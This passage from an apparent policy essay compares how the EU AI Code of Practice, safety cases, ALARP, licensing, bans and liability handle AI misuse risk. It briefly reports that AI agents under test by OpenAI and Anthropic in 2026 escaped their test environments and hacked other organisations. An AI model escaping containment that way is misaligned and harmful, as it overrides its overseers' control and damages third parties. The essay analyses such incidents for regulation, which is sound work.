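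An invented case shows how much the developer decides for itself. A company worries that criminals will use its new model to attack hospital networks. It expects 40 attempts a year and estimates that the unprotected model would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, which means two more successful attacks. If each costs €20 million, the added harm is

40 × 0.05 × €20 million = €40 million a year.

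Safeguards that stop 85% of this harm reduce it to €6 million.

| Step | What happens in the example | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the tiers | A model in the middle tier completes 20% to 60% of a set of simulated attacks. The risk is acceptable up to €10 million a year | The test, the boundaries and the €10 million |
| Estimate the risk | The model completes 45% of the attacks. With safeguards, the expected harm is €6 million | The method and the assumptions |
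| Add a safety margin | The company doubles the estimate to €12 million | The factor of two |
| Decide | The risk is above the limit, so the company holds the model back | How to judge this risk together with the others |
| Improve and repeat | Better safeguards stop 90% of the harm, leaving €4 million, or €8 million with the margin. The company releases the model | Which safeguards to add |

With a margin of 1.5 instead of two, the first estimate would have come to €9 million, and the company could have released the model without improving anything. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a figure. It also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate". If the company had used one, it would be hard to tell whether it had added a margin.

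CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers set their criteria in advance, because they then can't relax them just before a release. This constrains developers only loosely, since they may revise their frameworks later if they record what they changed and why. Companies do revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026. The Code also doesn't require developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risk, so the hospital attacks would count equally against a model that sped up medical research and one that wrote advertisements.

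### The model report

The developer records its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. There it has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. In the example, the company might write that its case depends on the safeguards stopping at least 88% of the harm. At that rate, €4.8 million of harm would remain, or €9.6 million with the margin, just under the limit. If a new jailbreak lowered the rate to 80%, the company would have to update the report and reassess the risk.

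The report also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with what testers can get out of the model at full strength. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model produced. The developer attaches any reports by outside evaluators or explains why it used none.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The developer must send it by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has already received an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer normally has to send an update at least every six months. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

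This is much more than most developers tell the public. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, whereas a British nuclear operator needs an inspector's consent before taking important steps. The regulator could therefore receive a weak justification on the same day the model is released.

### Models that count as similarly safe

The Code reduces some of these duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release, and if it qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates either.

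This sensibly saves effort on small or weaker models, but an earlier model does not have to go through the full procedure to become a reference. It also qualifies if it went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both came out that spring, so they meet the date condition without any assessment under the Code. Yet o3 had already matched expert virologists on a written test, and Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards.

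The Code's method of comparing a new model with a reference model resembles how American regulators cleared the ASR hip by comparing it with older hips, some of which were bad. The Code is stricter in that it compares measured abilities as well as design. But it lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that has been through the full procedure can become a reference for later ones. Small increases can therefore add up along a chain of comparisons.

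### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has met its legal duties. The Commission enforces the Act. For general-purpose models, it can demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

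The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 developers and focused on systemic risk (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is about one person for each developer contacted, which leaves little capacity to repeat a company's tests.

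No known case has tested a developer's decision to accept a misuse risk. The closest case concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was studying the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The investigations would examine how the companies controlled their models during tests, not whether they were right to release one.

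Lawyers disagree about how much the EU AI Act covers (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). As Huxiu explains, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to assess risks during development as well, but if the exclusion applies, the Commission may have no power to enforce that promise.

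A challenge to a release decision would avoid that problem, but in the hospital example the Commission would have to show that a safety margin of 1.5 was not "appropriate", with no official figure to compare it with. It could look at the margins other developers use, since the Code defines "appropriate" partly by industry best practice. But if every developer had chosen a small margin, that comparison would help the company.

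## Where the methods carry over to AI and where they fail

To challenge a developer's safety margin, the Commission would need a standard from outside the AI industry. Older industries could supply one if their methods work for AI. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each of the nine cases.

| Case | Who sets the limit | What they weigh against the risk | Who bears the risk | If the judgement is wrong |
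|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industrial sites | HSE sets the outer limits, and the operator argues that the risk is ALARP | The cost of further safety measures | Workers and neighbours | Inspectors can demand changes |
| Sapien heart valve | The FDA, with outside advisers | Longer survival | Patients who consented | Follow-up studies may change how doctors use it |
| Abbott pacemakers | The manufacturer rates the flaw, and doctor and patient decide on the update | The danger of the update | The patient | Another update, or surgery |
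| Opana ER | The FDA | Pain relief | Patients and people who never had a prescription | Withdrawal, after five years |
| ASR hip | Nobody set a failure rate for withdrawal | Expected advantages over other hips | Patients | Recall, but only surgery removes the implant |
| Anthropic's biological risk | Anthropic | The benefits of staying among the leading developers | Anyone | Anthropic can add safeguards or pause releases |
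| Estimate of AI-enabled bioterrorism | Nobody yet | The cost of safeguards, including blocked research | Anyone | New trials change the estimate |
| AI models after release | The developer, or a government by special order | Usefulness to customers | Anyone | Withdrawal within a day if hosted, never if the weights are public |
| EU rules | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The rules require no weighing of benefits | Anyone | Reassessment, restriction, recall or fines |

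The people at risk from the heart valve, the pacemaker and the artificial hip were patients who hoped to benefit from them. In all four AI cases, anyone could be a victim. British industrial sites and Opana ER are therefore closer models for AI misuse than most medical devices.

### Limits fixed in advance

Before testing a model, a developer that adopted this practice would write down how much harm it will accept and at what probability. Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit stated in deaths or money applies equally to hacking and biology, so the company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. The limit must specify a period and a region. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but making a biological weapon may take several years, so that risk could fall outside the limit.

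Copying a figure from another industry doesn't settle how strict to be, because those figures vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses one in ten million to illustrate what an AI developer might have to show. The survey's range includes both that figure and a limit 1,000 times stricter.

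A company could meet its risk limit by using artificially low estimates. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for any one expert to skew the overall estimate.

### The burden of proof

In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. AI developers often argue instead that a system is safe because their tests found no serious danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that aerospace engineers don't call a system safe just because it hasn't crashed in tests. They also have to show that they made careful decisions throughout its design.

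An AI developer would therefore have to start its argument before training, for instance by explaining what it will leave out of the training data, and keep the argument up to date until it retires the model. It would also have to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 10% on this point because its framework contained no risk modelling showing that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within tolerance.

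Safety cases have critics in engineering, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, as they are with AI. Placing the burden of proof on developers is still worthwhile, because missing evidence then counts against release. But a developer can formally meet that burden and still have overlooked the main danger.

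### Safe design before filters

Ziosi and colleagues apply the engineers' order of preference to AI by starting with the training data, then the model's behaviour, and then the filters and access rules around the model. The fault that left Anthropic's contractors without classifiers for eleven months supports this order, because a similar fault could not give a model knowledge it had never learned.

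Under this rule, before relying on a classifier, a developer would have to explain why it could not remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. But the order is less dependable for AI than for machinery. Ziosi and colleagues report that filtering data may reliably remove knowledge of complex scientific fields but not simpler tendencies, such as abusive language. Methods for making a trained model forget something often only suppress it. Developers should therefore test how long each safeguard lasts instead of assuming that those earlier in the order are stronger.

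### A record that can change

A record modelled on those for medical devices would compare releasing a model with releasing it later or to fewer people. Anthropic's published account did not include this comparison. Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions this uncertain. They describe robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures.

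The invented cyberattack example from the opening section shows how this could work. The developer's limit was £1 million of damage a year. With 1,000 attempts a year, the protected model would cause £500,000 of damage if anyone could use it and £100,000 if the developer vetted its customers. With 10,000 attempts, the figures would be £5 million and £1 million. Only vetted access stays within the limit in both cases, so a developer that can't predict the number of attempts has a good reason to vet customers, unless vetting would prevent large benefits.

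The developer would also have to say beforehand what evidence would lead it to reopen the decision, because risks can change after release. In van Lier and colleagues' playground example, children have burned themselves on unchanged equipment as summers have become hotter. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues list three kinds of useful evidence: where companies have installed a model, how people use it, and what harm follows. Most disclosure of this evidence is voluntary and patchy, and a developer would have to connect it to the assumptions in its original estimate.

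### No defined use

Unlike the Sapien, a general AI model has no single purpose or defined group of users. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some people compare AI to electricity, whose producers can't foresee every use or take responsibility for it.

Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem and don't hold people responsible for every consequence of their actions. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count, such as large disasters caused by a single event. A developer can assess the risk of a biological attack without predicting what else people will do with its model. This failure is therefore partial for the worst misuse, though an incomplete list of harms will still leave gaps.

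### Attackers who adapt

Pacemaker manufacturers have to reassess a flaw when it becomes easier to exploit. AI developers could do the same by giving each safety judgement an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use a model, and requires a new safety case once actual improvements exceed that allowance.

When attackers adapt, the older methods take more work to apply to a hosted model but remain usable. For an open-weight model they fail in principle, because a developer can revise its judgement of the risk but can't change or withdraw the copies that attackers already have.

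### Catastrophe without a record

Nuclear engineers also had few major accidents to count, so they estimated the chance of one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI researchers now similarly break attacks into stages, and trials can measure how much a model helps with some of those stages.

The number of attackers remains the hardest part to estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about malicious groups. Sharing this knowledge could narrow the estimates, so this failure is largely a matter of degree, though an estimate may never be reliable enough to justify a release by itself.

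### Strangers and diffuse benefits

The FDA's test of what reasonable patients would accept fails in principle for AI misuse, because the victims never chose the product. But British safety law never relied on consent, and it sets a stricter risk limit for neighbours of a dangerous site than for its workers. In the United States, according to Koessler and colleagues, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

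A developer can't treat its product's popularity as a substitute for consent. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish risks that society accepts from risks that are ethically acceptable, because people may accept a technology for lack of information or alternatives. They also consider who has the power to accept the risk and whether victims can get redress.

The benefits are just as hard to assign. Koessler and colleagues explain that shipping regulators once took a ratio from aviation to decide how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific advance may be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it.

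ALARP partly avoids this difficulty because it requires only the cost of the next safeguard, which a developer could estimate from computing bills and the number of legitimate requests a filter blocks. The method is therefore less accurate for choosing AI safeguards, but still usable. It comes close to failing in principle when the decision is whether a model is worth releasing at all, because no common measure covers a cured disease, a saved hour of office work and a small chance of an epidemic. HSE left the comparable question about nuclear power to Parliament and the public.

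### Good practice that lasts for months

A British inspector can check most workplaces against established good practice, but a code describing the best AI safeguards may be out of date before anyone approves it. Deferring to the "state of the art" does not solve this problem, for the reason Fraser and Bello y Villarino gave about the AI Act.

The best answer is to keep the goal fixed and let the method change. Koessler and colleagues favour limits on risk partly because a developer can meet them with safeguards invented after the regulator set them. At each release, the developer would compare its safeguards with the best ones then in use and justify any difference. This failure is a matter of degree, but it makes ALARP much harder to enforce, because the inspector has to examine a new technical argument every few months instead of checking that a machine has a guard.

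### Adding up risk across developers

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how risky their models were compared with competitors'. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

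A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker needs to know that this is true, that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, and that the total risk won't rise. Companies struggle to measure even their own models, and they keep some safeguards secret. The total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

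Suppose 100 people a year want help with an attack, and a competitor's poorly protected model would help any of them, but only 60 know about it. If a second developer drops its safeguards, its model may help the other 40. The number of assisted attackers would then rise by two-thirds, even though an equally dangerous model was already on sale.

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it is responding to. This is better than matching the competitor, but if every other company stayed just above the least careful one, safeguards across the industry could still end up nearly as weak as that company's.

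The size of the added risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Suppose an attacker had a 1% chance of success before modern AI, has 5% with existing models and would have 6% with a new one. The increase is one percentage point over existing models and five over the world before modern AI. A developer could report both figures to show the new model's contribution and the cumulative increase in risk.

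Some people reject the comparison on moral grounds. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes regard the added risk as low when several laboratories already handle a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone outside them can monitor the total risk.

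A single company can't fix this failure even in principle, because it doesn't control its competitors and so can't keep the industry's total risk within a limit. A government could set a total and divide it among developers. US regulators did something similar on a small scale when they replaced separate rocket launch limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit about equal to their sum. However, that limit covers only a single launch. A national limit on AI would also miss foreign developers and open weights already in circulation.

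*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms keep racing when the risk is low and stop when it is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Requiring developers to disclose their models' abilities to a regulator could therefore help even before anyone agrees on a limit.

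### A limit set by the party that profits

Companies in other industries also have a self-interest in their risk decisions. Device manufacturers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971, and a British factory makes the first calculation of what safety would cost, but a regulator can reject their conclusions. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that leading AI developers' frameworks don't meet the basic expectations for risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst possible accident is far less severe than human extinction.

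This failure is a matter of degree because a law could correct it, though doing so would be expensive. Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators would have to examine each company's estimates in detail and might need to make their own.

### A tiny chance of unlimited harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a problem for any method that multiplies probability by severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite, so even a negligible chance of a model release causing one would outweigh everything else. The paper briefly suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may stop adding safeguards once their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

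ALARP doesn't work as a calculation if the harm is infinite. A safeguard that makes the harm even slightly less likely then has infinite value, so no cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including never releasing the model. The same reasoning could also rule out withholding the model, if there were a tiny chance that it would prevent some other catastrophe.

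Counting only people now alive makes the harm finite. With HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, the loss of everyone would come to

8 billion × £1.65 million = £13,200 trillion.

A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £13.2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £132 million on it. If it lowered the chance by one in a million, the maximum would be £132 billion. No available evidence can distinguish between those probabilities, so the developer could justify almost any budget.

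ALARP is more helpful as a procedure, because an inspector can ask what more the developer could do and compare the answer with good practice without estimating the probability of extinction. But British law allows this only for risks below the unacceptable limit, and van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Someone would first have to set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes, which ALARP can't supply.

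### Approval before release

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI regulation with drug regulation before this law.

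One proposal is based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for use. This would be practical partly because few companies can afford to build such models. But it would be difficult to write a complete list of requirements and to find experiments that reliably show that a model meets them. A company might also use a model internally without permission.

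The idea had powerful supporters in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, spoke of releasing models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block models with a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against giving it overly broad power. It also proposes fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz (2026) compares other details).

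Opponents worry about how officials would use that power. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and notes that the June executive order on AI disclaims any licensing scheme. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval of a tool that generates speech may be unconstitutional, and argues instead for voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats. Testing only whether a model helps with weapons would interfere less with speech, but a hostile official could still delay a decision. In a discussion published by Lawfare, former White House adviser Dean Ball considered why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require such vetting.

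A weak form of approval might change little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, a US government testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law had a similar weakness, because it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug.

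Requiring approval from a single regulator would take the final decision away from the company that profits and let the regulator monitor the total risk, but it would not determine how much risk to accept. The FDA, for example, cleared the ASR XL hip for sale in the United States by comparing it with earlier hips that had failed too often.

### Fixed prohibitions

A government could instead forbid the release of any model with certain abilities. It wouldn't need to estimate how many attackers exist, and a company couldn't get an exemption by claiming large benefits. Some developers already have voluntary versions of this rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development".

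However, the wording can make the prohibition ineffective. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario requires that model. If two companies built equally dangerous models, each could say that the scenario would occur without its model, and neither model would reach the threshold. A legal prohibition would have to be based on what a model can do, regardless of what else is available.

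Koessler and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a rule based only on ability can be too strict because it ignores how likely harm is. Britain could ban 2-naphthylamine because the ban affected only one chemical, but banning a general-purpose model would also remove all its harmless uses. A ban is therefore better suited to a narrow ability with few legitimate users, or to an open-weight release that nobody could reverse, than to every capable model.

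### Precautionary rules

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution. Van Lier and colleagues propose a broader form of precaution for autonomous robots. They would treat the robots' introduction as a social experiment that proceeds in small steps and stops if nobody can limit or justify the remaining risk. For an AI model, the steps might be internal testing, release to a few vetted users, and then release to the public.

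Releasing a model in small steps reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 99% chance of including no such user. Each step also delays the model's benefits.

Koessler and colleagues cite critics who make a similar complaint about ALARP, calling it vague and saying that it leads to harmful caution and holds back innovation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino see it as a reasonable balance between precaution and proportionality. Their view is more convincing for the choice of safeguards, where ALARP at least requires a comparison of costs. It is less convincing for an irreversible release, where too much caution causes delay but too little may have permanent consequences.

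### Liability and insurance

Courts could make developers pay for harm their models help cause, leaving each company to decide how much to spend on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that liability, regulatory approval and insurance together prevent drug companies from competing by cutting safety. It describes AI liability as underdeveloped and notes that customers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

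Liability could also weaken the excuse that a competitor was just as careless. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable. An AI developer that adopts a safeguard and later drops it may be especially likely to be held liable, because it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

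Before a court can do this, somebody has to show which models the attacker used. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, because they normally set prices from past losses and AI-enabled catastrophes have no such history. The largest disasters would also exceed what a company could pay. At HSE's value for preventing a death, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost £1.65 trillion in deaths alone. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it no extra reason to guard against a disaster ten times as large as one that would already bankrupt it.
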